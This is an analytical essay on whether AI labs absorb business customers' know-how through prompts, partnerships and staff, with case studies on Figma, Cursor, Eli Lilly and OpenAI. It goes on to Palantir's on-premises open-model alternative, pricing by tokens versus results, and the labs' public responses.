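Nadella argues that with AI, the buyer is the one who has to reveal something. A model without access to the insurer's rules will give generic advice about a burst pipe. To get advice worth buying, the insurer has to share the knowledge in its manual as well as pay for the model, and the more it shares, the better the advice.

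He then argues that the imbalance grows, because the seller "learns more and more about you" while you find out very little about what it has learned. The seller learns from what he calls exhaust, meaning prompts, the tools that agents use and especially corrections. He also mentions evals, the tests a company uses to decide whether a model's answers are good enough. Meanwhile the labs train on public data, restrict what customers may do with the models' output, and "reserve the right to learn from customer usage and interaction data". He concludes that if all the learning goes to one side, the money will too. He quotes Karp on customers' wish to own the means of production, and writes that the present arrangement causes exactly the transfer they fear.

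Nadella is right that a customer has to reveal what it knows to get good answers, but calling this "paying" is misleading. The insurer no longer has the roughly $110,000 a year it spends on tokens, but it still has its manual after sending it, and it is no worse off commercially until a competitor benefits. Nadella mostly doesn't show how that would happen, though his argument depends on it.

The exhaust he describes is nearly all Customer Content. Prompts and corrections are Input. When an agent looks up a policyholder's earlier claims, its request is Output and the records that come back are Input. Evals can stay largely in-house. If the insurer tests a model on 500 old claims, the lab receives the claims, but the insurer can grade the answers on its own computers. Under the standard business terms, neither lab may train on any of this unless the customer agrees. The Next Web's *Nadella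 says you pay for AI twice* summarizes his point as "Every fix teaches the model", which is wrong for a business customer that hasn't agreed to training.

The lab would therefore have to get the knowledge some other way. The insurer might have opted in to training or joined a partnership on different terms, an adjuster might have used a personal account, or the lab's staff might have learned something indirectly. Nadella doesn't mention opt-ins, personal accounts or partnerships. He comes closest to naming a route when he remarks on the rights that labs reserve, but he doesn't cite a clause or name a lab. His remark describes the labs' consumer terms fairly well and also fits the usage records that the training clause doesn't cover, but it doesn't fit corrections that an adjuster sends under a business contract.

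PPC Land points out that Nadella also gives no estimate of how much value passes to the labs this way. It offers a counter-example from HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software. According to the documentation for HubSpot's connector to Claude, Anthropic doesn't train on data shared through the connector unless customers give feedback or opt in.

An insurer could also lose some of its know-how through a software supplier that uses Claude and trains models of its own, even if the insurer had negotiated excellent terms with Anthropic. HubSpot's terms suggest this risk. HubSpot has a setting that governs whether it may use a customer's data to improve its AI models, and a separate feature that draws on customers' accounts to build a shared commercial dataset. In July 2026 it published new terms covering the feature, then withdrew them within four days after customers asked how the setting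 and the feature interacted.

Serving a request doesn't change a model's weights, and a lab that deletes prompts after thirty days doesn't accumulate them. Without training, the claim that the seller learns "more and more" can be true only if knowledge builds up in its employees' memories and its business records. Employees are the more likely route for a lab that keeps to its contracts, but Nadella says almost nothing about them.

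### How a lab's staff learn from customers

Labs work most closely with customers that are their design partners. Kahn writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have design partners, companies in various industries that often get early access to new models in return for helping test them. The labs often learn much more about how these companies use the models than they would from ordinary customers.

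Suppose the insurer becomes a design partner. Every week its best adjuster joins a call with the lab's product managers and tells them where the new model went wrong. She explains that it keeps approving claims for slow leaks because it ignores the staining on the floorboards. They also learn from her that a claims tool needs to handle photographs well, that insurers want a reason attached to each refusal, and roughly what an insurer would pay. She volunteers all of this because she wants the model to improve.

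Engineers who work at a customer's site can learn even more. To connect the model to the claims system, they have to find out how the department runs, including its unwritten workarounds. They may also see years of loss records that the insurer never puts in a prompt. Palantir built much of its business by placing engineers with its customers this way.

A lab learns less about any one customer from sales and usage records, but the records cover all of its customers. *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore* (Chavez, 2026), by the founder of a company that sells privacy software, argues that the labs publish what they learn this way. OpenAI studied 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise, sorted them by task and job title, and matched them with the companies' financial results. Anthropic analyses a million API transcripts for each of its Economic Index reports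 on how people use Claude. Chavez accepts OpenAI's statement that its models don't learn from ChatGPT Enterprise customers, but says that the company itself does.

He is right that this is valuable, though more for choosing which product to build next than for copying any one firm. Chavez also writes that OpenAI's contract lets it use de-identified, aggregated customer data to improve its products and add features. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's promise not to use Customer Content to improve its services, and the insurer should ask OpenAI how it reconciles the two.

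A board seat is the rarest kind of access and may be the most revealing. Directors see a company's plans, accounts and problems before outsiders do. They owe the company loyalty and may not pass its secrets to another employer. But a director who also runs product development at another company can't forget what he learned in board meetings when he does that job.

The labs' confidentiality clauses apply to much of this. A product manager who put the sixty-day rule into a claims tool would be using the insurer's confidential information for a purpose the contract doesn't allow. The insurer would have more trouble objecting to a tool that handles photographs well. The lab could have learned from any adjuster that photographs matter in insurance, and the clauses exempt what the lab develops independently. Most of what a supplier learns from its customers is this general, and every software company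 uses it. The practice becomes objectionable when a lab gets the information by letting a partner believe that the lab has no plans to compete.

### Figma and Claude Design

Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, has complained of roughly this. Figma sells software for designing apps and websites. Mike Krieger sat on its board until April 2026. He had been Anthropic's chief product officer and was by then helping to lead Labs, the Anthropic team behind a new design product.

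Figma reported Krieger's resignation on 14 April in a filing with the American securities regulator and said he wasn't leaving over any disagreement (Esther, 2026, *Mike Krieger Exits Figma Board as Anthropic Targets the Canvas*). Three days later Anthropic announced Claude Design. On 20 April, at a private event, a Figma director asked Field about his relationship with Anthropic.

*How A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud* (Konrad, 2026) reports Field's reply, which two people in the room confirmed. Field called Krieger "a great guy" who had been "awesome on the board", but said of Anthropic, "They were not consistently candid in their communications." He was surely borrowing from OpenAI's board, which used almost the same words when it fired Sam Altman in 2023.

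The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* gave a fuller account in June. As Kahn relays it, Anthropic had been developing the design tool with Figma and another design company, Canva. Figma withdrew from the launch after discovering that the product competed with its own features much more directly than Anthropic had, in Figma's view, indicated.

So Field's complaint is about candour. His quoted remarks don't accuse Anthropic of training on Figma's data or copying its code, and he made a point of praising the one person who had sat in Figma's boardroom. Konrad's sources said Anthropic hadn't expected a quarrel, which might mean it thought Figma understood the plan. The two companies could honestly disagree about this, because a tool that turns a written description into a first draft can look like a helpful addition to Figma in January and, as models improve, like a replacement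 for it in April.

The evidence is still better than in any other case here. The dates are public, the collaboration was real, and the complaint comes from the head of the company concerned. It is still unknown what Krieger learned as a director, whether he left the room when the board discussed AI products, and when Anthropic decided how far Claude Design would go. If he sat through discussions of Figma's product plans while his own team was building Claude Design, he had a serious conflict of interest even if he never passed on what he heard.

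Figma kept working with Anthropic. In May it announced partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI to connect their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, to its software (Çelebi, 2026, *Figma partners with OpenAI and Anthropic to launch in-house AI agent*). It did so probably because its customers wanted those tools and refusing to work with them would have hurt Figma more than Anthropic, though Field may also have forgiven Anthropic.

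### Cursor and Claude Code

Cursor, an AI code editor, relied heavily on Claude. Anthropic then released its own coding agent, Claude Code, which largely overtook Cursor in popularity. The venture capitalist Jason Calacanis has alleged that Anthropic used data from Cursor to help develop Claude Code. Kahn, who reports the allegation, notes that Calacanis was an early backer of Palantir and counts him among accusers "with axes to grind". Kahn cites no document or witness supporting the allegation and reports no reply from Anthropic.

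Cursor sent Anthropic information a competitor could use. When a programmer asks for a change, an editor like Cursor chooses the relevant files, adds its own instructions and sends them to the model with the request. Anyone who read a few thousand of those prompts could work out how Cursor picks the files and words the instructions, which is a good part of what makes such an editor work. The programmers' later requests would also show which of Claude's edits had failed.

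But those prompts were Input under the contract. If Anthropic trained on them without permission, or let the Claude Code team read them for ideas, it broke the training or confidentiality clauses. Calacanis would need evidence of a breach, such as records of who opened Cursor's prompts in the months before Claude Code was released.

Anthropic could also have developed Claude Code without using its customers' prompts. Its billing records would have shown that coding made up a growing share of its sales. Cursor was publicly available, so anyone at Anthropic could install it and see what it did well. Anthropic also employs many programmers, who could test a coding tool in their daily work. The success of Claude Code is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic misused its customers' data or know-how.

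Cursor's more ordinary problem was that its supplier could undercut it. A hypothetical coding app that charges $100 a month and spends $80 of that on tokens at the lab's list price keeps $20. If the lab spends $30 running the model for the same requests, its own app could charge $60 and still keep $30. The lab can do this without knowing the customer's secrets, as long as programmers like its product about as much. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic competes with the customers buying its AI models* (2026), a summary of The Information's report, Anthropic's shift to charging by usage also drove up customers' bills and led companies such as Uber to cap their employees' use.

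### Eli Lilly and Anthropic's drug programme

Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, has pointed to the drug industry, where Anthropic formed partnerships with Eli Lilly and other companies and later said it intended to start its own drug development programme. Palihapitiya was an early investor in Palantir, as Kahn points out, and co-hosts a podcast with David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and a critic of Anthropic.

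Both halves of Palihapitiya's observation are public facts. He implies that Anthropic learned the trade from its partners and now intends to compete with them. Anthropic describes the programme as a way to improve its Claude tools for scientists. Kahn says it isn't clear whether Anthropic would sell any drug itself or leave that to a drug company.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a company that has never tried to develop a drug will struggle to build good tools for people who do. But a programme that begins as practice could still produce a valuable molecule. Lilly has the most to lose from sharing its records of what didn't work and why. A drug company publishes its successes and patents its promising compounds, but the records of its failures can save a rival years of effort. If Lilly's scientists put those records into prompts or discussed them with Anthropic's staff, the wording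 of the partnership agreement matters a great deal. Nobody has reported what Lilly shared or what the agreement lets Anthropic do with it.

An AI company can bring a drug to late-stage trials. Kahn reports that in July 2026 Insilico Medicine was moving a lung drug into Phase III, the large human trials that normally come last before a regulator decides. Insilico had used AI to find both the drug's target and its molecule. A lab that wanted to sell drugs would have to pay for such trials or find a partner that would, and the obvious partners are companies like Lilly. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason not to be caught misusing those companies' data.

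### OpenAI and the mathematicians

Nearly all these accusations are aimed at Anthropic. In the closest case involving OpenAI, two mathematicians used its tools, and OpenAI later published a solution to the problem they were working on.

In Chavez's account, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent most of a year on the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. They used several AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. By August 2026 they had a key result, which they kept quiet while they wrote it up. OpenAI heard rumours of a breakthrough and set roughly 10,000 AI agents to work on the same problem. On 7 September Buckmaster posted his results and said that his progress had leaked. OpenAI announced its solution the next day.

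Chavez says OpenAI at first wouldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's sessions had improved its models. Two days later, after an internal review, OpenAI said Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way", including through training.

The second statement deserves more weight because it is more specific and followed a check, though it is still OpenAI's account of its own records. The first may be more useful to a business customer, because it shows that OpenAI didn't know offhand whether two particular people's work had reached its models. OpenAI then answered the question in two days. The insurer could reasonably ask for a contract that entitles it to the same review if a suspiciously good claims tool appears.

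By OpenAI's own account, a rumour was enough to direct it to the problem. A hint that a problem can be solved shows a lab where to use its computing power. Chavez exaggerates when he writes that "Knowing where someone is digging is worth almost as much as the gold," since 10,000 agents still had to do the mathematics. Contract clauses about Customer Content don't protect against rumours. Most businesses deliberately give the same kind of hint when they launch a product.

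### What Amazon did with its sellers' data

Large platforms faced this accusation long before AI labs did. Amazon sells its own goods on its website alongside those of independent merchants. In November 2020 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, took the preliminary view that Amazon was using the merchants' private data to compete with them. The data included how many units each merchant sold, its revenue and how many shoppers looked at its offers. The Commission believed this data fed into the systems Amazon's retail business used to decide what to sell and at what price.

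Amazon disputed this. In December 2022 it gave the Commission a binding promise not to use such data in its own retail business, and the Commission closed the case without ruling that Amazon had broken the law.

Amazon could do this without opening anyone's files. If a merchant discovered that people would pay $25 for a folding car-boot organiser, Amazon could see that in the sales figures. A lab's usage records reveal much less, because they count tokens without recording what the tokens were for. Customers' prompts would reveal far more than anything Amazon had, but the labs' contracts already restrict how prompts may be used. Amazon's example shows that a company that competes with its own customers will be tempted to use whatever data its contracts don't restrict. A customer should get the limits in writing before the supplier has a competing product, as OpenAI's American government customers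 did when it promised not to use their content "for commercial advantage".

Chavez prefers to compare the labs to Google. In 2004 he was selling pricing software to media companies and urged them not to sell their advertising space cheaply through Google. Google learned who read what and how much advertisers would pay to reach them, and soon advertisers could reach the same readers elsewhere on the web for much less. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2022. Google can't have caused all of that, since classified advertising and readers were moving online anyway. But it did damage newspapers without starting one, so companies that feel safe because no lab would enter their industry may still be at risk.

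### Which customers are exposed

Kahn thinks most large companies have little to fear, because Anthropic is not about to process corn like Archer-Daniels-Midland or build airliners like Boeing. He considers it far-fetched that Anthropic means to enter every industry, and he distinguishes entering an industry from building tools that make Claude easier to use there.

He is right about those companies. A lab that obtained every document Boeing has ever put in a prompt would still need factories, suppliers, test pilots and a regulator's approval for each aircraft. It would face far fewer obstacles in competing with a software company. If the company's product is mostly a good interface to the lab's model, the lab already owns the expensive part and can build the rest in months.

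Start-ups that sell AI tools to a single profession are therefore among the most exposed. Shopifreaks names Harvey, which serves lawyers, and Rogo, which serves bankers, as targets of Claude's new legal and finance features. It also lists GitHub Copilot and Cursor among the coding products that Claude Code has overtaken. Copilot belongs to Nadella's company, Microsoft, so one of Microsoft's own suppliers has overtaken it.

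Such companies also depend on the lab for the quality of the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it weakened the model for customers who were using it to build their own AI software or hardware, without telling them, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap is starting to look a lot like Microsoft's*. After complaints, Anthropic said it would at least notify customers when it served them a weaker model. A coding start-up that keeps all its secrets can still lose to the lab if the lab reserves a better model for its own team.

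Kahn distinguishes between entering an industry and selling tools to it, but selling tools could still hurt the home insurer. Anthropic won't sell home insurance, which would require licences, a great deal of capital and people to inspect damage. It might well sell a claims tool to every insurer in the country. If the home insurer makes its money by spotting slow leaks that its competitors miss, a tool that spots them for everybody would remove that advantage.

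How much that hurts depends on what the insurer's alpha is. Many insurers probably already investigate claims made in a policy's first sixty days, and a lab could learn to do this from any of them. The flat-roof surcharge is based on the insurer's own loss records, which a lab can't reconstruct from general knowledge of the trade. An insurer can use a lab's claims tool and stay ahead if its edge comes from records like these, or from its agents' long acquaintance with local builders. But if its edge is mainly competent paperwork, it will probably lose that edge to a good enough model, whether or not anyone at the lab reads its prompts.

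Before it becomes a design partner, the insurer should find out whether the lab's people on the weekly call also build products, and get the lab to promise notice if it decides to build one for insurers. It could also ask for a rule against sharing what its adjusters say with the team building that product. A large insurer might get these terms, but a start-up that needs early access to the next model probably won't, even though it has much more to lose.

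Kahn counts Palantir among the companies with reason to worry. Its platform connects other companies' models to a customer's data, and a lab could build similar software.

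## Palantir's remedy of models that the customer controls

Palantir's alternative is to run the model on the customer's own computers, so that no lab processes the prompts. That would block most of the ways a lab could learn an insurer's methods. It would also cost the insurer a good deal of money, give it a somewhat less capable model, and leave it relying heavily on Palantir.

### The system announced with Nvidia

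On 29 June 2026, two days before Karp's CNBC interview, Palantir and Nvidia announced that Palantir would build custom models for the American government from Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open-weight models. They aimed the announcement at government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, though Nvidia also mentioned commercial businesses.

The models run on what Palantir calls its Sovereign AI Operating System. It combines products Palantir already sold: Foundry, Ontology, AIP, and Apollo, which installs and updates the rest. Customers can run it air-gapped, meaning cut off from any unsecured network. Constellation Research's *Palantir and Nvidia build sovereign, on-premises AI reference architecture* lists the hardware in the standard design, which includes systems with eight Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips.

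By November Karp was presenting the same combination as Palantir's main opportunity. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI as the company's next growth* (2026) quotes him promoting "ontologized, fine-tuned open-weight models" on the third-quarter earnings call. He presumably meant open models that Palantir has trained further on a customer's data, organised by Ontology.

### A burst-pipe claim that stays in the building

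Suppose the home insurer buys the system. Engineers from the insurer and Palantir load a Nemotron model onto the insurer's machines and fine-tune it on 20,000 old claims, each with the adjuster's final decision. The same kind of training would spread the insurer's skill to its rivals if a lab did it, but here the new weights stay on the insurer's disks, and only the insurer's staff can use them.

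When a claim arrives, Palantir's software checks which records the adjuster may see, collects the policy, the photographs and the relevant rules, and sends them to a model running on a machine a few metres away. The model recommends payment. The adjuster sees signs of a slow leak, refuses the claim and types her reason, which the software stores with the model's mistaken recommendation. The insurer can later use this record to test or train a model.

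No lab receives the prompt, the answer or the correction, and the usage records stay on the insurer's premises. The insurer can also read the model's reasoning, because whoever runs an open-weight model sees every token it produces.

Some information could still get out. An insurer would find it hard to air-gap a claims system that receives photographs from policyholders' phones, so it would depend on its own firewall. Palantir's engineers would also learn how the claims department works while setting up the system.

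The protection for customers' data in this system comes mainly from where the model runs, although Karp credits Ontology. If the insurer used Ontology with Claude on Anthropic's computers, the software could limit what went into each prompt, but the insurer would need a contract to control what happened to the prompt after it arrived.

### What Palantir advises institutions to do

In July Palantir published a white paper, *Institutional Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, which Gough summarises for cryptocurrency investors in *Palantir Just Made the Case for Crypto with AI*. The white paper stresses zero data retention by suppliers. It also advises staying free to switch models while keeping ownership of data and workflows, and verifying the computers that do the work instead of trusting whoever runs them.

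Zero data retention matters mainly to customers who use someone else's computers, so Palantir can't be telling everyone to give up hosted models. The labs' newer safeguards partly serve the same goal by storing prompts in the customer's own cloud account.

Palantir's *How Institutions Make Their Decision Systems Digital, Sovereign, and Compounding* sets out a practical method in eight steps, three of which put the work into software. An insurer, for example, would break claims handling into separate decisions and record who may make each one. It would describe claims, policies and houses in Palantir's Ontology, along with permitted actions such as "send to an investigator". Then it would have adjusters use the system on live claims, because a system that nobody relies on produces no useful evidence.

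The insurer collects that evidence in three more steps. First, the software records what the model proposed, what the adjuster did and how the claim turned out. The insurer then searches these records for repeated exceptions and overrides, which show how good adjusters really decide. Finally, it throws out duplicates, obsolete rules and unreliable judgements.

The last two steps use what is left. The insurer writes tests based on real cases and tied to results it cares about, such as claims it wrongly paid. It then uses those tests to improve the system, starting with prompts, rules, tools and the choice of model. Palantir recommends training a model only if a specific weakness remains after those changes.

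The eight-step paper's advice is good, and more modest than Karp's interviews. Karp spoke for customers who get "no value" from the labs' models, while Palantir writes that "Frontier intelligence remains extraordinarily valuable." The company's nine-point statement equated control of your weights with control of your fate. The eight-step paper instead says that an institution need not put all its operating knowledge into any model's weights, and that most workflows will never produce their own model. Palantir wants the knowledge to build up in Ontology.

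### A small model in a hospital

The same paper describes an early experiment at a hospital that receives about a thousand outside referrals by fax on a typical weekday. Software has to separate the referrals from other documents. Staff had checked about 5,000 cases as part of daily quality control. Palantir trained a small model, with one billion parameters, on some of these cases. It then compared that model with the language model already doing the job, using cases held back from training.

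| | Small adapted model | Model already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Referrals missed | 16 | 50 |
| Other documents mistaken for referrals | 55 | 17 |

The percentages imply that the test had roughly 570 referrals and 200 other documents. The small model therefore accepted more than a quarter of the documents it should have rejected, compared with about 8 per cent for the other model. A hospital might tolerate that error rate, because a missed referral can leave a sick patient waiting, while a false one wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. Palantir leaves the choice to the hospital, and says the hospital still has to agree to the settings before anyone deploys the model.

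The small model also used 46 per cent fewer tokens in total and 99 per cent fewer output tokens. Much of this reduction came from dropping the written explanation of each decision and a long prompt full of rules. The insurer couldn't save as much, because it has to tell policyholders why it has refused their claims.

This is Palantir's own account of one trial, and sorting faxes is among the easiest tasks for a small model. Still, it is fair evidence that a customer doesn't need a frontier model for every task, and that a few thousand decisions by the customer's own staff can make up for a large gap in general ability.

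### How far behind open-weight models are

For harder work, the customer gives up some capability. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Nemotron is also American, so by this measure it is presumably at least as far behind as Ergo.

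*How far behind is open-source AI?* measures how many months an open model trails the first closed model to reach the same score on an index of several tests. By this measure, the gap was nearly ten months around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and has since been as small as 2.2 months. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of three months on its own index, and compared the difference in ability to that between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

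These averages may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. The insurer's old claims can serve as a private test, so it should try the models on a few hundred of them before trusting any index.

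Many American buyers also can't choose the best open model. Constellation Research's *Palantir, Nvidia bring Nemotron open models to sovereign AI* notes that many organisations don't want Chinese models or aren't allowed to use them. In July Kahn relayed a Reuters report that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. With such limits, a customer that had already downloaded a model's weights could keep running it but might never get the next version.

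With a six-month lag, the insurer's model would roughly match the best closed models of early June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That is probably good enough to judge a plumber's invoice, but an agent that has to trace a suspected fraud through forty files may need a more capable model, and a rival using this month's Claude would have the advantage there.

The insurer could send only its difficult cases to Claude and keep the rest in-house. Palantir's platform allows this, since it still offers closed models. But the difficult cases need the insurer's best judgement, so those prompts would contain more of its alpha than the thousands kept in-house.

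### Machines, staff and security

The insurer's thousand claims a day come to about 14 million tokens, or 160 a second on average. This load is so light that eight of Nvidia's best chips would sit idle most of the time. If a server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, the insurer would pay $100,000 a year for it, before electricity, Palantir's software and maintenance staff. It now spends $110,000 a year on tokens. With ten times as many claims, the token bill would be $1.1 million and the same server might still be enough, so owning it could save money.

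Palantir seems to recognise this. According to Constellation Research, it recommends the design to customers that already own such chips and need both fast responses and control of their data. A smaller company could rent a cloud computer and run an open model there. The lab would then get nothing, though the cloud provider would still process the prompts.

theCUBE Research's *Open Model, Closed Environment*, by the head of a consultancy that helps companies build AI they control, puts the burden on staff well: "you take the 3 a.m. page." When the model stops answering during a storm, the insurer's own engineers have to get up and fix it. They also have to install security updates, control who can use the model and watch for misuse.

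A fine-tuned model is one more thing the insurer has to guard. A model as small as the hospital's fits in about two gigabytes, so a departing employee could carry years of the insurer's claims experience out on a memory stick. The model can also weaken the insurer's internal controls. Palantir's software can stop a call-centre worker from opening fraud investigation files, but a model trained on those files might repeat details from them to anyone who asks. The insurer should leave such files out of the training data or restrict who can use the model.

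### Paying for tokens or for results

Karp argues that the labs would charge for results if their models were as valuable as they say. Kahn writes that Palantir prices its own products this way and that some consulting firms have begun to do the same.

Suppose the insurer gives a model 1,000 claims. Each claim costs thirty cents in tokens, and each one the model handles correctly saves five dollars of an adjuster's time. A lab paid by results would take Karp's 30 per cent of the saving. The example leaves out the cost of fixing mistakes, which the insurer would bear either way.

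| Claims handled correctly | Saving | Bill for tokens | Bill for results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | $4,500 | $300 | $1,350 |
| 200 | $1,000 | $300 | $300 |
| 50 | $250 | $300 | $75 |

The insurer does better paying for tokens if the model gets more than a fifth of the claims right. Below that, it does better paying for results, and if the model got only 50 claims right, paying for tokens would lose the insurer money. So a customer should want Karp's kind of pricing only while it doubts that the model works.

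That leaves Karp's real question of why a lab would accept $300 when it could have $1,350. Kahn replies that general-purpose technologies are rarely priced by their value to the customer. An electricity company charges per unit, whatever the customer does with it, and Microsoft doesn't ask for a share of a deal won with a PowerPoint presentation. Competition is probably also part of the answer. If one lab asked for $1,350, another could offer to do the work for $300.

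The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a unit of electricity does the same work every time, while a customer may pay for tokens that produce a wrong answer. The lab's model also largely determines how many reasoning tokens the customer pays for before it replies, whereas a power company doesn't control how much electricity a customer's appliances use. These bills can grow quickly. Uber spent its AI budget in four months and then capped employees' spending on coding agents at $1,500 a month, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Palantir CEO has a blunt verdict on OpenAI and Anthropic*.

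Kahn thinks that charging for results would make the loss of know-how worse. Just to calculate its bill, the lab would have to know which claims the model got right, which ones an adjuster overruled, and what an adjuster's time costs. At present the insurer can keep all of this in its own claims system. Kahn adds that companies usually hand whole tasks to outsiders only when the tasks aren't central to their business, and handling claims is central to an insurer's.

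The same problem arises with Palantir if it charges by value, because it then has to agree with the insurer on how much the system has saved. The records can stay on the insurer's machines, but Palantir's negotiators will learn a good deal about the insurer's claims costs.

Running an open model replaces the token bill with hardware costs, which are easier to predict. theCUBE Research therefore gives the system full marks on cost, but it doesn't count Palantir's fee. Palantir's operating margin in the first quarter of 2026 was 60 per cent by its own adjusted measure, so its software isn't cheap, though customers may be getting good value.

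### Palantir's own promises about data

Palantir's assurances about outside model providers don't cover what Palantir itself may do with a customer's data, so the insurer needs a separate promise about that.

Palantir has promised at least one large customer that it will limit how it uses the customer's data. In 2023 NHS England, which runs the English health service, awarded a contract worth up to £330 million to a group led by Palantir for a platform to connect its data. International Policy Digest reports that Palantir may not commercialise the NHS's data or use it to train AI models. These restrictions are close to what OpenAI promised the American government. But a regional insurer has far less bargaining power than a national health service and may not get the same terms.

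In its privacy white paper, Palantir (2024) lists limits on use, data minimisation, and retention and deletion among its governance principles, and matches them with features of its platforms. These features help an insurer control its own staff, but they don't replace a contract clause that binds Palantir.

The insurer should ask for that clause and make sure it covers usage records, feedback and whatever Palantir's engineers learn on site. An engineer who spends six months setting up one insurer's claims system may then set up a competitor's, and he can remember that checking the floorboards saved a lot of money without copying any files.

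### Leaving Palantir

Even if Palantir never misuses anything, the insurer may find it hard to leave. It would own its data and its model's weights, and could use both elsewhere. But theCUBE Research points out that Palantir owns AIP, Foundry, Ontology and Apollo, which the customer only licenses. The hardware in the design also comes from one company, Nvidia.

The insurer's rules, permissions and workflows would by then be written for Palantir's software. Stardog's *Data Sovereignty* argues that a company can lose its independence this way "even if there is zero traditional data exfiltration". Stardog sells competing software, but Palantir's own reasoning supports the point. If an institution's lasting advantage builds up in its decisions, exceptions and outcomes, and it records them in Ontology, it will depend more on Ontology every year.

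Palantir tests sovereignty by asking whether an institution can replace a model without rebuilding its business context, and whether it can keep working while it tries out the next one. The company says models, providers, prices, hardware and training techniques will keep changing, but it doesn't list its own Ontology among them or ask whether a customer could replace it. An insurer that could switch from Claude to Nemotron in an afternoon would therefore pass, even if it needed three years to move off Palantir.

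Palantir has a commercial reason to draw the line there. The Business Engineer observes that Palantir needs models to become cheap but doesn't need to win the market for them. If models are cheap and interchangeable, customers can spend more on the software that connects them. OpenAI wants to sell that software too. In February it released Frontier, which links a company's systems and, in OpenAI's words, builds "durable institutional memory". A customer that moved its rules into Frontier would have the same difficulty leaving, and OpenAI would also own the model.

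Some governments already worry about depending on Palantir. French leaders said in June that they would favour domestic suppliers and described the relationship with Palantir as creating "new strategic dependencies", according to Virtru, which sells data-security software. International Policy Digest argues that whether the NHS could leave Palantir's platform without severe disruption matters more than whether Palantir can sell NHS data.

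The insurer can ask the same thing before it signs. It should get the right to export its rules, permissions and decision history in a documented format that other software can read. Then, once a year, it could try to process a day's claims without Palantir.

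## How the labs, commentators and customers responded

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't publicly answer Karp's charge about customers' data. Later that summer, each made a statement about training on such data when it announced a new storage system, but neither statement mentioned him.

### July

Neither lab had directly responded to Karp by 11 July, ten days after the CNBC interview, Tim Higgins (2026) reported in his Wall Street Journal column *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI*. An unnamed insider at one of the labs told him, "We would be fools reacting to Karpian theatrics," and added that Karp was promoting his own business.

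Neither Sam Altman nor Dario Amodei appears to have publicly addressed the accusation later that month. Amodei answered a different criticism on 28 July, the day after Karp appeared on Fox Business. Nvidia, Palantir and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting open AI models, and Anthropic had not. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* that Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. He disputed the claim that giving everyone access to powerful AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

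That exchange matters to Palantir because its remedy depends on running open models on customers' machines, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic takes an insurer's claims manual. OpenAI's position in the exchange also matched Palantir's, a few weeks after Karp had accused OpenAI of taking customers' know-how.

The labs' silence isn't evidence either way. An innocent lab might stay quiet to avoid prolonging the news coverage or quarreling with a company that brings it customers, and a guilty one would have even more reason to do so.

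### What the labs said later

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a system that checks for misuse without retaining customers' text. It wrote then that it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data "unless customers explicitly opt-in". It also gave "preserving their competitive advantage" as one reason customers need their information protected, which is the closest OpenAI came to discussing alpha.

Anthropic went further on 1 September, writing that it had not introduced its thirty-day retention rule in order to train on customers' data, and that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will".

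OpenAI described its current policy, while Anthropic also made a claim about its whole past, which a single counterexample would disprove. Anthropic would be taking a considerable risk if it knew the claim was false, because a former employee could expose it and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive customers about their data. The statement is therefore some evidence that the claim is true, though the insurer still cannot check it.

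"Enterprise data" and "explicit permission" are also looser than the contracts' terms. "Enterprise data" probably doesn't cover an adjuster's personal account, and Anthropic might count a thumbs-down she gives at work as "explicit permission". Anthropic's sentence also doesn't mention the models' hidden reasoning, although Adam Fish had asked in Fortune six days earlier that the labs address it.

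Both statements answer the part of Karp's accusation that people usually mean by "stealing", which is training on a customer's data without permission. The storage systems that came with them answer his question about where data is cached, at least for customers that qualify. Neither statement addresses his claim that the tokens create no value, or his questions about why customers shouldn't control the weights and whether a supplier would enter its customer's business. A start-up selling software to lawyers would most want an answer to the last question, but a lab that plans to sell more tools to lawyers can't easily give a reassuring one.

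### Karp's supporters

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, quickly backed Karp. After some journalists called the interview a "crash-out", or public meltdown, Sacks wrote on X that their reaction was a clue that Karp was saying something "extremely insightful", according to Axios. On his podcast, Sacks called Karp "exactly right" and argued that OpenAI and Anthropic form a duopoly that leaves businesses with too little leverage over their own data and infrastructure, Fortune reported in mid-July.

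In a post that Higgins quotes, Sacks listed Claude Science, Claude Security, Claude Legal and Claude Code, and wrote that each took Anthropic into a category previously served by companies building on its models. He described Anthropic's method as "Watch where value is being created, then move in directly."

The list is decent evidence that Anthropic competes with some of its customers, but much weaker evidence that it takes their data or know-how, because Anthropic could learn that lawyers are buying AI without reading a law firm's prompts. Chamath Palihapitiya's point about Eli Lilly and Anthropic's drug programme is also better evidence of competition than of taking.

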